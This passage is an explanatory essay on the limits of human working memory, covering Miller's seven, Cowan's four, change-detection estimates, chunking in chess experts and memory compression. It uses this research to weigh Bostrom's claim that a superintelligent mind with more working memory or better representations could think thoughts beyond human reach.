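# Working memory and depth of abstraction: the human limits and what a mind without them could do

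## What does the claim say, and what do its terms mean?

Working memory is the small amount of information that a person keeps available and can operate on while thinking. The psychologist Nelson Cowan estimated in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001) that it holds about three to five separate items. Some writers on superintelligence, meaning machine intelligence far beyond the best human minds, argue from this limit that a mind with more working memory, or with better ways of encoding problems, would think thoughts that people cannot think, and not just think human thoughts faster.

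The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of the claim in *Superintelligence* (2014). He lists ten advantages that digital minds could have over biological ones and discusses working memory under the fourth, storage capacity. He writes that people hold "some four or five chunks of information" at a time, and that digital hardware makes larger working memories possible. Minds with them might "intuitively grasp complex relationships that humans can only fumblingly handle via plodding calculation."

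That is nearly all he writes about it, and he adds two caveats. He warns against comparing human working memory directly with a computer's RAM, and in an endnote he calls the chunk figure an oversimplification, since the number varies with the task and the kind of information. His wider case doesn't depend on this advantage, because he needs only one of the ten to be large enough, and he accepts that some of the others may prove illusory.

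Bostrom's one illustration of what "grasp" might mean is in another endnote. It concerns Boolean concepts, which are categories with a logical rule for membership, such as "red, and either round or striped". He cites work by Jacob Feldman from 2000, according to which the difficulty of learning such a concept is proportional to the length of the shortest formula that expresses the rule. People already struggle when the formula has three or four conditions. A mind with more working memory would presumably take in a rule with ten conditions the way a person takes in "red and round".

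### The terms

Psychologists usually reserve the term working memory for storing information and rearranging it at the same time. Suppose a caller reads out a six-digit code and the listener repeats it under her breath until she finds a pen. She is only storing it. If she has to type the code in backwards, she must also rearrange it while she remembers it, which is much harder. Without rehearsal, the contents of working memory last some 15 to 20 seconds, according to the review *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*. The capacity of working memory is the number of separate items it holds reliably.

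What counts as one item depends on what the person already knows. A chunk is several elements that someone has grouped and handles as one, so the letters of "window" take up one place in working memory for a reader of English and up to six for someone who has just learned the alphabet. Chunks can also contain other chunks. *Autonomous Learning with High-Dimensional Computing Architecture Similar to von Neumann's* (2025), which proposes a computer design that borrows from psychology, describes a cycle in which working memory combines pieces into a chunk, stores it in long-term memory, and later recalls it and combines it with others into a new chunk.

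A binding is a temporary link between elements. A waiter may remember that the table ordered a beer, a wine and a water, and remember all three faces, but still put the beer in front of the wrong guest because he has lost the binding between drink and face.

A representation is the form in which a mind or machine encodes a problem, and it determines what is easy to see in that problem. In Roman numerals, 48 times 19 is XLVIII times XIX. The quantities are the same, but the tens and units no longer line up in columns, so the multiplication method that children learn at school doesn't work.

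Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve new problems without relying on learned knowledge. A traveller uses it to work out an unfamiliar ticket machine whose labels she cannot read. Psychologists typically test it with figural problems that require inductive and deductive reasoning, as *Short-Term Storage and Executive Working Memory Processing Predict Fluid Intelligence* explains. It is relevant here because researchers have repeatedly proposed working memory as its main mechanism, though *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* disputes this.

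### Where the load comes from

Multiplying 48 by 19 without paper illustrates most of these terms. One common method splits 19 into 10 and 9, then 48 into 40 and 8.

| Step | Calculation | Numbers to hold during the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 × 10 = 480 | 48, 19 |
| 2 | 40 × 9 = 360 | 480, 48, 9 |
| 3 | 8 × 9 = 72 | 480, 360, 8, 9 |
| 4 | 360 + 72 = 432 | 480, 360, 72 |
| 5 | 480 + 432 = 912 | 480, 432 |

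No single step is difficult. The memory load is highest at the third, where the person must compute 8 × 9 while remembering 480 and 360. Those four numbers are already about as much as an adult can hold, and the table undercounts the load. It treats 480 as one chunk rather than three digits, and it leaves out the carried digits in the two additions and the need to remember which step comes next. Someone can get every product right and still fail by forgetting 480.

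*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) describes a man doing addition in the same position. He can easily hold the rules in memory but not the partial sums and counters, so he needs paper. The paper then says that any computation of more than a few steps needs such external storage. That is a little strong, since practised adults can do five-step sums in their heads, but the paper is right that intermediate results exceed people's memory long before the rules do.

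The person can also make the problem easier without paper. Nineteen is one less than twenty, so 48 × 19 is 960 − 48, which is 912. She now has to hold at most two numbers at once. Representing the problem differently has reduced how much she must keep in mind, without enlarging her working memory.

### Nesting depth and abstraction height

People call both a tangled sentence and an advanced theorem "many levels deep", and the phrase runs together two quantities that behave quite differently.

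Nesting depth is the number of unfinished levels that a person must keep in mind while dealing with an inner one. Suppose a cook leaves a sauce to answer the telephone, then asks the caller to wait while she opens the door. At the door, she has two unfinished levels to keep in mind, the sauce and the call. Step 3 of the multiplication is nested in the same way, because 8 × 9 is part of 48 × 9, which is part of 48 × 19. A computer program tracks its unfinished levels on a stack, which is a list of places to return to. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) applies this idea to people, and predicts that they will make more errors when a learned rule is so demanding that carrying it out overflows both working memory and this mental stack.

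Abstraction height is the number of layers of concepts a person learns one after another, with each layer resting on earlier ones. In *Mathematical Education* (1990), the mathematician William Thurston calls mathematics a tall subject and compares it to scaffolding, because adding a layer is not hard once the lower ones are solid but is impossible before then. He observes that many calculus students cannot add fractions correctly. These students are missing a lower layer, though their working memory may be perfectly good.

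Height can grow because learning compresses ideas. Thurston writes that after a long struggle with an idea, a person can file it away and "use it as just one step in some other mental process." In fifth grade, he realised that the answer to 134 divided by 29 is 134/29. He had seen the division as a tedious chore, and now saw the fraction as an object that needed no further work. *Questions, Explanation and Synthesis in Service Mathematics* (2026) uses the term encapsulation for this change from a process of several steps to an object for later thought.

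*A language for mathematical knowledge management* (2008) traced the chain of earlier definitions beneath every definition in a database that drew on works by Suppes and Munkres. The longest chain had a length of 32, and the mean was 10.77. Students of topology use the concepts at the top of such chains without special effort, even though nobody can keep 32 unfinished levels in mind.

Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression is all you need*, made a similar measurement on MathLib, a library of hundreds of thousands of definitions, lemmas and theorems written in a language that a computer can check. For each entry they counted the layers beneath it, which they call depth and Thurston would call height. They then compared the entry's length as written with its length after replacing every defined term by its definition, down to primitive symbols. The written length stayed about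 the same at every layer, while the expanded length roughly doubled with each layer and reached about 10^104 symbols for the longest entry.

A high concept, then, takes no more space on the page than a low one. A library of formal proofs cannot show whether the same is true in the head. *The human brain and mathematics* (2021) discusses Gray and Tall's idea that abstraction compresses complicated phenomena into "thinkable concepts". According to the paper, forming such mental units probably has little to do with compression in the statistical sense, the removal of redundancy. Still, the two measurements are a problem for any quick argument that a small working memory puts a low ceiling on human thought. Mathematicians have built up dozens of layers of abstraction while holding only a few items in mind, by teaching each generation to treat the previous layer as a single step.

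### In principle or in practice

Bostrom defines quality superintelligence as a system "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". He admits that the notion is murky and explains it by comparison. He suggests that without the brain structures that support complex language, *Homo sapiens* might have been just another species of ape, and that a new set of structures with a comparable effect would make people superintelligent. A qualitative advance in this sense makes new thoughts or tasks possible.

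"Within reach" has two meanings. An advance is qualitative in principle if no amount of time would otherwise have been enough, and qualitative in practice if no realistic amount would have been.

Bostrom himself concedes that humans can, in principle, compute anything a machine can. He relies on the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine, an idealised device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, can compute whatever any step-by-step procedure can. An average person with unlimited scrap paper and time could do a Turing machine's work by hand, and by that standard would be the equal of any superintelligence. Bostrom replies that this is the wrong standard for his purposes, because he is interested in what a system can do with finite memory and in reasonable time. A typical person with an IQ of 85 could learn to carry out a Turing machine's steps, but presumably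 would never come up with general relativity independently. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, also describes the limit as what humans cannot do "in practice".

An example from Aksenov and colleagues shows how far apart the two senses can be. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose its shortest proof has 10^100 lines. A patient reader could in principle check it line by line, but in practice no human ever will. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) points out that artificial agents a billion times faster than people would be no better able to cope with a proof of that length. A billionfold speed-up would still leave the equivalent of 10^91 lines.

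The dispute over the claim depends largely on whether it means an advance in principle or in practice. Critics who insist that people can work through anything a machine can, given time and paper, are denying an advance in principle. They can be right even if defenders are also right that there is an advance in practice, because no human team would finish some problems in a thousand years. The word "grasp" complicates the claim further, because the Church–Turing thesis is about answers, not understanding. A clerk who follows rules for a century might write down a correct result without knowing what it means. So even someone who accepts that people and machines can reach the same answers in principle may doubt that they can have the same thoughts.

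### More room and better representations

The claim has two parts, which writers often confuse. The first, about capacity, is that a mind able to keep more items available at once would see relations that people can only piece together. The second, about representations, is that a mind with better ways of encoding a problem would find easy what people find hard, even if it held no more items than they do.

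Bostrom drew this distinction before the book, in a short essay also titled *Superintelligence* (2009). He separated better computational architectures and learning algorithms from processing power and memory capacity, called the former "qualitative" advantages, and thought they might matter more, though they are harder to predict. In the book, he lists working memory among the advantages of hardware, and new mental modules and algorithms among those of software. He illustrates the software advantages with vision. Reconstructing a three-dimensional scene from the patterns on two retinas takes an enormous amount of computation, yet it feels effortless, while textbook geometry feels hard, because the brain has dedicated machinery only for the first. A mind with similar machinery for engineering or programming would have a large advantage over people at those tasks, whatever the size of its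 working memory.

The two parts of the claim, about room and about representations, need different evidence. Evidence about room comes from studies of how much people can hold in working memory, and whether those who hold more can do new kinds of things or only make fewer mistakes at the old ones. Evidence about representations comes from cases where people with the same capacity could suddenly do something new after a change of notation or concepts, as with place notation for numbers. Such cases don't support the claim about room.

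Bostrom's own illustration from Boolean concepts is a borderline case. The rule "red or round but not both" takes four conditions when written with only "and", "or" and "not": red and not round, or round and not red. People begin to struggle at that length. Someone who has learned to treat "exactly one of" as a single idea needs only two conditions, red and round.

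## How many items can a person hold in mind at once?

Outside psychology, the usual answer is seven. The number goes back to the psychologist George Miller, who collected measurements of three abilities in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956). All three came out near seven, but Miller argued that the agreement was probably an accident.

One ability was naming a single stimulus. Listeners heard one tone at a time from a numbered set and gave its number. They never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but with five or more they made frequent mistakes. Miller measured their performance in bits. One bit distinguishes two equally likely alternatives, and each further bit doubles the number. Listeners reached a ceiling of about 2.5 bits, or six tones, no matter how many tones were in the set. The ceiling was about five levels for loudness, four for saltiness, and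 ten or more for the position of a pointer on a line. The average over all the measurements he could find was 6.5 alternatives.

The other two abilities were counting at a glance and immediate memory. Observers who saw a random pattern of dots for a fifth of a second made no errors with up to five or six dots, and had to estimate beyond that. People can repeat back about seven digits straight after hearing them, a limit psychologists call memory span.

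Miller at first expected memory span to be limited by bits of information, as the ability to name tones is. Seven decimal digits, about as many as a person can remember, contain about 23 bits. If that were the limit, people would remember only two or three words chosen at random from a list of 1,000, because each word contains about 10 bits. A researcher named Hayes tested this prediction with several kinds of material.

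| Material | Bits per item | Items expected if memory held 23 bits | Items remembered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary digits | 1 | 23 | about 9 |
| Decimal digits | 3.3 | 7 | about 7 |
| One-syllable words | 10 | 2 or 3 | about 5 |

Nine binary digits carry 9 bits of information and five words carry about 50, so the information in memory rose more than fivefold while the number of items fell by less than half. Miller concluded that the amount of information limits the naming of tones, while the number of items, which he called chunks, limits memory. Judging the number of dots didn't fit a limit of seven either, since he guessed that people could tell apart 20 or 30 levels of numerousness. He suspected that the recurrence of seven was "a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence".

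Cowan (2015), in *George Miller’s Magical Number of Immediate Memory in Retrospect*, finds it odd that Miller's famous article led to so little research for about 40 years on how many items a person can hold in mind.

### From seven to four

Someone who hears seven digits silently repeats the early ones while the later ones arrive, and she may group 1, 9, 8 and 4 together as a year. The number of digits she recalls depends on this rehearsal and grouping as well as on how much she can hold in mind. In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, Cowan therefore looked for experiments that prevented both.

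One way to do this is to briefly show people more items than they can hold in mind. In 1960, George Sperling flashed twelve letters in three rows of four for a twentieth of a second, and people could write down about four of them. They had seen more than that, because when a tone straight after the flash told them which row to report, they got most or all of its letters. When the tone came a second later, they averaged only 1.3 letters from the row, or about four for the whole display. Cowan's explanation is that the full image fades within about a second, and people can move only about four letters into a more lasting store before then.

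Cowan's group ran a similar experiment with sound. Participants played a computer game about rhyming pictures and ignored a voice reading lists of digits. Now and then the game stopped, and they had to enter the latest list in order. Adults got 3.5 digits right on average, whether the list was short or long. When they paid attention to the lists, they averaged 5.4 and got more right on longer lists. The constant score across list lengths is better evidence for a fixed limit than the 3.5 itself, because people who were rehearsing or grouping the digits should have done better on longer lists, as they did when they paid attention.

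Experimenters can also make rehearsal difficult by having people repeat a word, such as "the", while they listen to a list of words. If every list uses the same few words, people can't rely on long-term memory to tell the lists apart. Cowan derived 17 estimates from nine studies of this kind. All but one were between three and five items, and the exception was 2.4.

That agreement comes partly from how he selected the data. He left out two estimates of about 4.8 because he presumed that repeatedly whispering a letter had not stopped people from rehearsing, and one of about 6 because the experimenters had presented the items in groups. These reasons are sensible, but including those estimates would widen the range. Some results also fell below the range. In one experiment, people recalled only 2.7 components of Chinese characters. Those components have no familiar spoken names, and Cowan guessed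 that they look alike and interfere with one another.

A rival view at the time was that short-term memory is limited by time, not by the number of items, because each item fades unless the person rehearses it. Cowan thought this dispute was nearly impossible to resolve, since newer items may have displaced a memory that seems to have faded. But one experiment by Dylan Jones and colleagues fits a limit on the number of items. People saw dots appear one by one on a screen and then pointed to their positions in order. By Cowan's calculation, they got about 3.5, 3.8 and 3.2 positions right on lists of four, seven and ten dots, and a wait of up to 30 seconds made very little difference. Jones and colleagues thought people must have been rehearsing the positions somehow, while Cowan thought they were just holding three or four in mind.

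A similar number turns up in counting. In 1871, the economist William Stanley Jevons threw handfuls of beans into a box, glanced at them and guessed how many there were. In over a thousand trials, he was never wrong when there were four beans or fewer. Later experimenters timed people counting dots and found that each extra dot adds very little time up to four and much more after that.

Cowan bases his average of three to five items on these experiments, and individuals range from two to six. *The Magical Mystery Four* (Cowan, 2010) gives this average for young adults and specifies that the items must be meaningful. Cowan locates the limit in the focus of attention, which he thinks holds words, pictures and sounds alike. In *The value of a simple theory of working memory*, Morey, AuBuchon and Elliott (2024) conclude that a teacher cannot get around the limit by presenting some information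 in words and some in pictures, because both count towards the same three to five items. The three psychologists helped to organise a conference in Cowan's honour, so they are not neutral about his work. Other researchers still hold that people have separate limits for different kinds of material.

### The change-detection task

Many estimates come from a coloured-squares task that Steven Luck and Edward Vogel popularised in 1997. *Psychological proximity improves reasoning in academic aptitude tests* describes a standard version. Four or eight coloured squares appear on a screen for 150 milliseconds, and then the screen is blank for 900 milliseconds. One square reappears in the same place, and the participant says whether its colour has changed.

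Luck and Vogel showed people one to twelve squares. According to *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, people were nearly perfect with up to three, slightly worse with four, and much worse with more. Luck and Vogel also tried bars that varied in size, orientation, colour and whether they had a gap in the middle. People remembered all four features of a bar as easily as one, which suggested that the limit applies to whole objects and that extra features don't lower it. *Attention and binding in visual working memory* notes that later experimenters challenged this claim about features.

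To turn the answers into a number of items, researchers use the formula

K = N × (hit rate − false-alarm rate).

N is the number of squares. The hit rate is the proportion of changes that the participant notices, and the false-alarm rate is the proportion of trials without a change on which she reports one. If she sees eight squares, notices 70% of the changes, and has a false-alarm rate of 20%, then K = 8 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 4.

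If she remembers four of the eight squares, then half the time the returning square is one she remembers, and she answers correctly. The other half of the time, she has to guess. Suppose she guesses "changed" on 40% of those trials. When the square has not changed, she raises a false alarm on 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of trials. When it has changed, she catches the 50% she remembers and another 20% by luck, for a total of 70%. The formula subtracts the false alarms to remove the lucky guesses, which leaves 50%, the share of the squares she remembers.

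K is correct only if people do the task this way. If the whole display returns instead of a single square, researchers need a different formula, which *Test-retest reliability for common tasks in vision science* gives as K = N × (hit rate − false-alarm rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate). The same hit and false-alarm rates then give K = 8 × 0.5 / 0.8 = 5. K also underestimates capacity when attention lapses. If the participant in the single-square task daydreamed and guessed on a fifth of the trials, she would need a capacity of five, not four, to reach 70% hits and 20% false alarms.

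*Visual short-term memory capacity predicts the “bandwidth” of visual long-term memory encoding* reports average scores of 2.6 and 2.7 items in two samples. The better half of each sample averaged a little over three, and the other half about two. The averages are low partly because half of each score came from trials with four squares, where the highest possible score is four.

### Four or seven?

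Some researchers still defend a number near seven. The psychologist Juan Pascual-Leone holds that capacity grows by one unit about every two years from age three and may reach seven in adolescence. He objected that Cowan had counted only the things people remember, though keeping a task's procedure active also takes up capacity. Cowan replied that Pascual-Leone's tasks give people enough time to rehearse and group the items. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024) tested both points in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*.

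In Pascual-Leone's task, participants first learn to press a different key for each of nine visual features, such as the color red, a square shape, or a frame around the figure. They then see figures with two to eight of these features and press the key for each one they notice. The capacity estimate comes from a model in which each look at a figure distributes a person's units of attention over its features at random. Several units may land on the same feature, so a person can notice fewer features than she has units. Someone with seven units who looks at a figure with seven features should notice an average of 3.8 of them after one look and 6.2 after seven.

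Morra and colleagues showed 20 adults such figures for 80 milliseconds, followed by a pattern that wiped out the lingering image. The participants noticed 3.9 features out of seven. When the figures stayed on the screen for five seconds, they noticed 6.1. Across all the figures, the model's estimate of their capacity was 6.9 from the brief displays and 6.6 from the long ones, and the researchers concluded that long viewing does not inflate Pascual-Leone's number. This conclusion relies heavily on the model, because people noticed about four features at a glance, which implies a capacity of seven only if they scattered seven units over the figure and wasted some of them. The researchers also assumed, rather than measured, how many looks each display allowed. Cowan would distrust such a brief display followed by a mask, because people may not have had time to fill their memory even once.

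In another experiment, 50 adults did both Pascual-Leone's task and the task with coloured squares.

| Task | Method of estimation | Mean capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Squares, 0.12 seconds | Cowan's formula | 4.2 |
| Squares, 0.12 seconds | Model that assumes lapses on 5% of trials | 4.5 |
| Squares, 0.12 seconds | Model that infers the lapse rate from the answers | 5.6 |
| Squares, 5 seconds | Cowan's formula, with ten or twelve squares | 7.5 |
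| Features and keys, 5 seconds | Pascual-Leone's model | 6.5 |

Cowan's objection was right for the squares. When people had five seconds, they grouped the colours into football shirts or national flags, such as blue, white and red for France, and the estimate rose by more than three items. Nobody reported doing this in the features task, so his objection doesn't seem to apply there. Scores on the features task correlated more strongly with scores for squares shown briefly (0.48) than for squares shown for five seconds (0.29).

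Morra and colleagues infer that the features task and the brief squares draw on the same capacity, and that people use one unit of it on the procedure for the squares. If so, Cowan and Pascual-Leone have been measuring the same thing, and Cowan's number is lower because he counts only the items. The evidence for this is indirect. A correlation of 0.48 means that scores on one task account for just under a quarter of the variation in the other. The size of the gap also depends on how lapses are treated. It is about one unit if the researchers estimate the lapse rate with the model, and about two if they fix it at 5%. Morra and colleagues ran a further experiment with 15-year-olds to decide between these values, and settled on one unit.

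### Slots, precision or confusion

None of this explains why people can hold so few items. Cowan was more confident of the number than of its cause. He thought attention might have room for only about four items, or might cover all the items while their representations interfere with one another. Researchers have since developed three main explanations, which make different predictions about people's errors as the number of items grows.

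According to the slot account, memory has a few slots, each of which holds one object with a fixed precision, and nothing is remembered about an object that doesn't get a slot. Weiwei Zhang and Steven Luck tested this in 2008 by showing people up to six coloured squares and then asking them to pick the colour of one square from a colour wheel. Someone who remembers the square will pick a colour close to the right one, whereas someone who has forgotten it has to guess and may pick any colour. When the number of squares rose from three to six, guesses became much more common, but the other answers stayed about as accurate as before. The slot account predicts this result if people have about three slots.

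Paul Bays and Masud Husain reached the opposite conclusion in the same year. They showed people several items, brought one back slightly displaced or rotated, and asked which way it had moved or turned. Precision fell when they went from one item to two and kept falling as they added more, with no sudden drop at four. People also remembered an item more precisely if they were about to move their eyes to it, at the expense of the others. Bays and Husain argued that people divide a limited resource among all the items, so that each gets less as the number grows. They defended this view with Wei Ji Ma in a 2014 review. On this account, people with a K of four who see eight squares remember something about all of them, rather than remembering four and forgetting the rest. Each memory is so imprecise that they often can't tell whether the colour has changed, and the formula converts those errors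 into a count.

The slot model can explain the fall in precision from one item to two. Zhang and Luck, who also saw this fall, proposed that several slots can store copies of the same square, which together give a better estimate of its colour. But once there are more squares than slots, no slots are left for copies. The dispute therefore depends on whether precision levels off at three or four items, as Zhang and Luck found, or continues to fall, as Bays and Husain found.

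In Klaus Oberauer's interference account, people remember a display by binding each colour to its place. The account says that items remain in memory as the display gets larger, but that more of them compete at recall. When someone tries to recall the colour at the top left, the colours of other squares come to mind too. In 2017, Oberauer and Hsuan-Yu Lin analysed people's errors on the colour wheel. People sometimes gave the colour of a different square from the same display, and they did so more often when that square had been close to the right one, a pattern that pure guessing would not produce.

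Cowan's experiment with ignored digits gives Oberauer some support. When Cowan gave credit for digits in any order, adults got over 90% right on lists of four to six digits. Guessing inflates that figure, because no digit occurred twice in a list. Still, *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* raises the possibility that people remember most of the digits and that the limit applies to the links between digits and their positions.

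In 2014, Ronald van den Berg, Edward Awh and Ma compared the accounts directly by fitting 32 models to data from ten experiments. The best model combined elements of all three accounts. In that model, precision varied between items and between trials, and people remembered only some items, with an average of 6.4, which Morra and colleagues cite among the estimates closer to seven. People also sometimes reported the wrong item, but too rarely to account for most of the errors. Oberauer and Lin later found that their interference model fitted four of their own experiments better than either a slot model or a resource model. Each team preferred a model close to its earlier work, and they used different data, so it is too early to say which account is best. The simplest slot account, with a constant number of equally precise memories, does poorly in both comparisons.

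The accounts also differ on what a mind would gain from more capacity. If memory consists of slots, a mind with twenty slots could remember twenty coloured squares from one glance as sharply as a person remembers three. This account fits Bostrom's remark about chunks most closely, because such a mind would hold more of the same kind of items that people hold.

If memory is a divisible resource, a mind with five times as much as a person could use it to hold more items or to hold them more precisely. It might remember the colours of twenty squares as vaguely as a person remembers four, or remember the exact shades of four. The experiments behind this account mostly use colours, positions and angles, which people can remember with varying precision. It is less clear what precision would mean for the number 480 in the middle of a multiplication, or for one condition in a logical rule.

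If interference causes the limit, adding room would not help much, because the items are already in memory and the person confuses them. A waiter remembering twelve orders would benefit more from guests who look nothing alike than from space for a thirteenth order. A mind with greater capacity in this sense would encode each item so distinctively that recalling one didn't bring up the others. This would improve representation as much as room, so on this account the two parts of the claim about superintelligence are harder to separate than they first appear.

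## How does chunking stretch the limit, and where does it stop?

Someone who can hold only four items in mind can still remember far more than four letters or digits by grouping them into chunks. *The Magical Number Seven* describes one way to do this, which Miller called recoding. A person groups the incoming material, names each group, and remembers the names. Miller's example was a string of 18 binary digits, twice as many as people can usually repeat back.

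| Grouping | The digits | New names | Items to remember |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 101000100111001110 | none | 18 |
| Pairs | 10 10 00 10 01 11 00 11 10 | 2 2 0 2 1 3 0 3 2 | 9 |
| Threes | 101 000 100 111 001 110 | 5 0 4 7 1 6 | 6 |

Three binary digits can form eight patterns, from 000 to 111, so one octal digit, from 0 to 7, can stand for each pattern. Most people can remember six octal digits.

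In the early 1950s, Sidney Smith tested whether 20 people could remember more binary digits by recoding them into larger chunks. At first they could repeat back 9 binary digits or 7 octal digits. He taught each of four recoding schemes to five people, who studied it for five or ten minutes, until they said they understood it. All the schemes helped, but less than expected. Someone who can remember 7 octal digits should be able to remember 21 binary digits by grouping them in threes. The shortfall was greater for larger groups. Miller concluded that the translation has to be almost automatic, because otherwise people miss part of the next group while still naming the last one.

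Smith then drilled himself for much longer. He could remember 12 octal digits, 24 binary digits when he grouped them in pairs, and 36 when he grouped them in threes. Groups of four and five got him only to about 40, roughly as Miller predicted. A new name saves room only to the extent that it is short, and the names for these larger groups were ordinary decimal numbers. The group 11001 became 25, which is two digits to remember. A decimal digit can carry only about 3.3 bits, so twelve of them carry about 40.

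Miller thought that grouping lets people "break (or at least stretch)" their limits. Smith seems to have stretched his rather than broken it, since he still remembered about a dozen digits but had learned through practice to pack more information into each. SF, a subject trained on digit-span tasks, later took a related approach much further.

### Where chess masters keep their skill

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess masters could rebuild almost an entire position from memory after looking at it for five seconds. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) repeated his experiment with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. They used middle-game positions with about 25 pieces, and boards with the pieces shuffled at random.

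| | Master | Strong amateur | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces right, real positions | about 16 | about 8 | about 4 |
| Pieces in the first chunk recalled | 3.8 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Number of chunks recalled | 7.7 | 5.7 | 5.3 |

On the shuffled boards, the master did no better than the others, and all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. If the master simply had a larger working memory, he should have kept his advantage.

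To find the chunks, Chase and Simon filmed the players, timed each piece they put down, and treated a pause of more than two seconds as the start of a new chunk. Pieces that a player put down in quick succession were usually related, for instance because one defended the other, while pieces on either side of a long pause were related about as often as chance would predict. More than three quarters of the master's chunks were of three familiar kinds: chains of pawns, castled kings with the pieces around them, and clusters of pieces of one colour. In a further test with nine positions from a puzzle book, he placed 83% of the pieces correctly in the four games he recognised and 79% in the rest, so he wasn't relying on recall of whole games.

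Chase and Simon proposed that short-term memory holds only a label for each chunk, which the player uses to find the contents in long-term memory. On this view, all three players should have recalled the same number of chunks, and the master's should have been larger. But the master also recalled more chunks, and all three players recalled more than Cowan's three to five. Chase and Simon suggested that the master might have organised his chunks into some larger structure, or worked out where the remaining pieces ought to stand. They had tried to exclude such reconstruction from the count, but a master's guesses are often right, so they are hard to tell from memories.

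Skill does make a difference on shuffled boards, and three players were also too few to show otherwise. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) collected 13 experiments in which people saw such boards for up to ten seconds. The strongest players remembered more than the weakest in every experiment except Chase and Simon's. The advantage is small. A player rated 400 points higher on the Elo scale, which ranks chess players by their results, remembers about one more piece on a shuffled board and about five more on a real one.

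Gobet and Simon attribute the extra piece that masters recall to chance patterns on the shuffled board, not to a larger working memory. A player who knows more patterns is more likely to recognise one. Their computer model, whose only advantage is the chunks it stores from real games, also recalled random positions better as it learned more chunks. Guessing more doesn't seem to explain the extra piece, because masters put no more pieces on wrong squares than weaker players did. In a study from the 1920s, masters did better than other people only on memory tests that involved chess material.

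The same small advantage appears outside chess. *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) found it in 49 of 55 experiments, with material such as shuffled bridge hands, musical notes and lines of code. The correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, or 0.29 after a correction for unpublished studies with weak results.

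The chess results therefore show that expertise lies mainly in long-term memory. By a common estimate, masters know about 50,000 patterns, which take years of practice to learn. Working memory only has to hold a few labels for these patterns at a time.

### Chunking as compression

A computer can shorten a file by using short codes for common elements and longer codes for rare ones. Brady, Konkle and Alvarez argue in *Compression in Visual Working Memory* (2009) that chunking approximates this kind of compression. They illustrate it with a language of four letters. If every letter gets a code of two binary digits, the string ACAABAA takes up 14 digits. But suppose A makes up half of all letters, B and C a fifth each, and D a tenth. With the codes 0 for A, 10 for B, 110 for C and 111 for D, the same string becomes 0110001000, which is only 10 digits long.

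The saving depends on A being common. If all four letters were equally likely, the new code would average 2.25 digits per letter, worse than the original two. No other code would shorten random material much either, because there are too few short codes. There are 262,144 strings of 18 binary digits but only 2,046 strings of one to ten digits, so at most 1% of the longer strings could have a code of ten digits or fewer. Those short codes can be assigned to strings with an obvious pattern, such as 18 ones, but most random strings will need longer ones.

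Smith nevertheless remembered random binary digits by recoding them. Turning 18 binary digits into six octal digits reduced the number of items, which matters more for memory span than the number of bits. It didn't compress the information, since the six octal digits still carry 18 bits. Real chess positions can also be compressed, because some arrangements of pieces are much more common than others.

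Brady and colleagues tested compression with colours. People saw four objects, each a small coloured disc inside a larger one, for one second. A second later, they had to name the colour at one of the eight places. One group saw random combinations and remembered an average of 2.7 colours. For the other group, about 80% of the combinations came from a set of recurring pairs, such as red inside yellow. After more than 500 trials, this group remembered 5.4 colours. When the experimenters then made the pairs random, the group remembered only 3.0.

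Brady and colleagues concluded that people encoded the common colour pairs more compactly, which left more room for the rest. People do not seem to have remembered one colour of each pair and guessed its usual partner. That strategy should have led them to name the usual partner when a colour appeared with an unusual one, but they did so in only 9% of their errors on such trials, fewer than random guessing would produce. By the researchers' calculation, both groups held about 10 bits throughout, regardless of how many colours they remembered.

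This seems to contradict Miller, who found that memory is limited by the number of items, not bits. But the experiment can't settle the question, because a model based on chunks fitted the results almost as well as the calculation in bits. That model treats a familiar pair as one chunk, and does so more often the more familiar the pair is. A general limit of 10 bits is also hard to reconcile with people's ability to repeat back five random words, which carry about 50 bits. Brady and colleagues warn that the figure of 10 depends on how they assumed people encode colours.

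Fabien Mathy and Jacob Feldman, whose earlier work on Boolean concepts Bostrom cites, also connected chunking with compression in 2012. They suggested that people process redundancy automatically, so more compressible material takes up less working memory. A list such as 2, 4, 6, 8 would be easy to remember because a short rule generates it, even for someone who has never memorised it as a unit.

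Ngiam, Brissenden and Awh (*“Memory compression” effects in visual working memory*, 2019) doubt that the process is automatic. They repeated the experiment with recurring colour pairs, then asked people to name each colour's usual partner. Only those who could name every partner had remembered more colours. Brady and colleagues had found the same gain whether or not people noticed the pairs, but only three of the ten people in their first experiment had failed to notice them.

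Ngiam and colleagues think that people keep one colour or a label for each familiar pair in working memory and retrieve the rest from long-term memory when they need it. Their result is a correlation, so more attentive people may have been better both at learning the pairs and at remembering colours. But an experiment by Huang and Awh also fits their explanation. Familiar pairs helped only when people had more than a second to respond, as one would expect if they had to retrieve the colours from long-term memory. In an earlier experiment, Chen and Cowan taught people pairs of words until they knew them perfectly. People could then hold as many pairs as single unrelated words, so they held twice as many words but the same number of chunks.

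### Chunks of chunks

People also group material they have never seen before. A slight pause after every few digits makes a new telephone number easier to remember, even though the listener hasn't stored its parts in advance. *Hierarchical Working Memory and a New Magic Number* (Zhong, Katkov and Tsodyks, 2024) proposes a mechanism for this grouping and derives a limit from it.

In Zhong and colleagues' simulated network, each item has its own cluster of neurons. A burst of activity briefly strengthens the connections within a cluster, which allows it to fire again without new input. Only one cluster can fire at a time, so they take turns. Each additional item lengthens the wait between turns, and if a cluster waits too long, its connections weaken and the item is lost from working memory. The basic capacity, C, is the largest number of clusters that can keep taking turns. Zhong and colleagues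 chose settings for which C is four.

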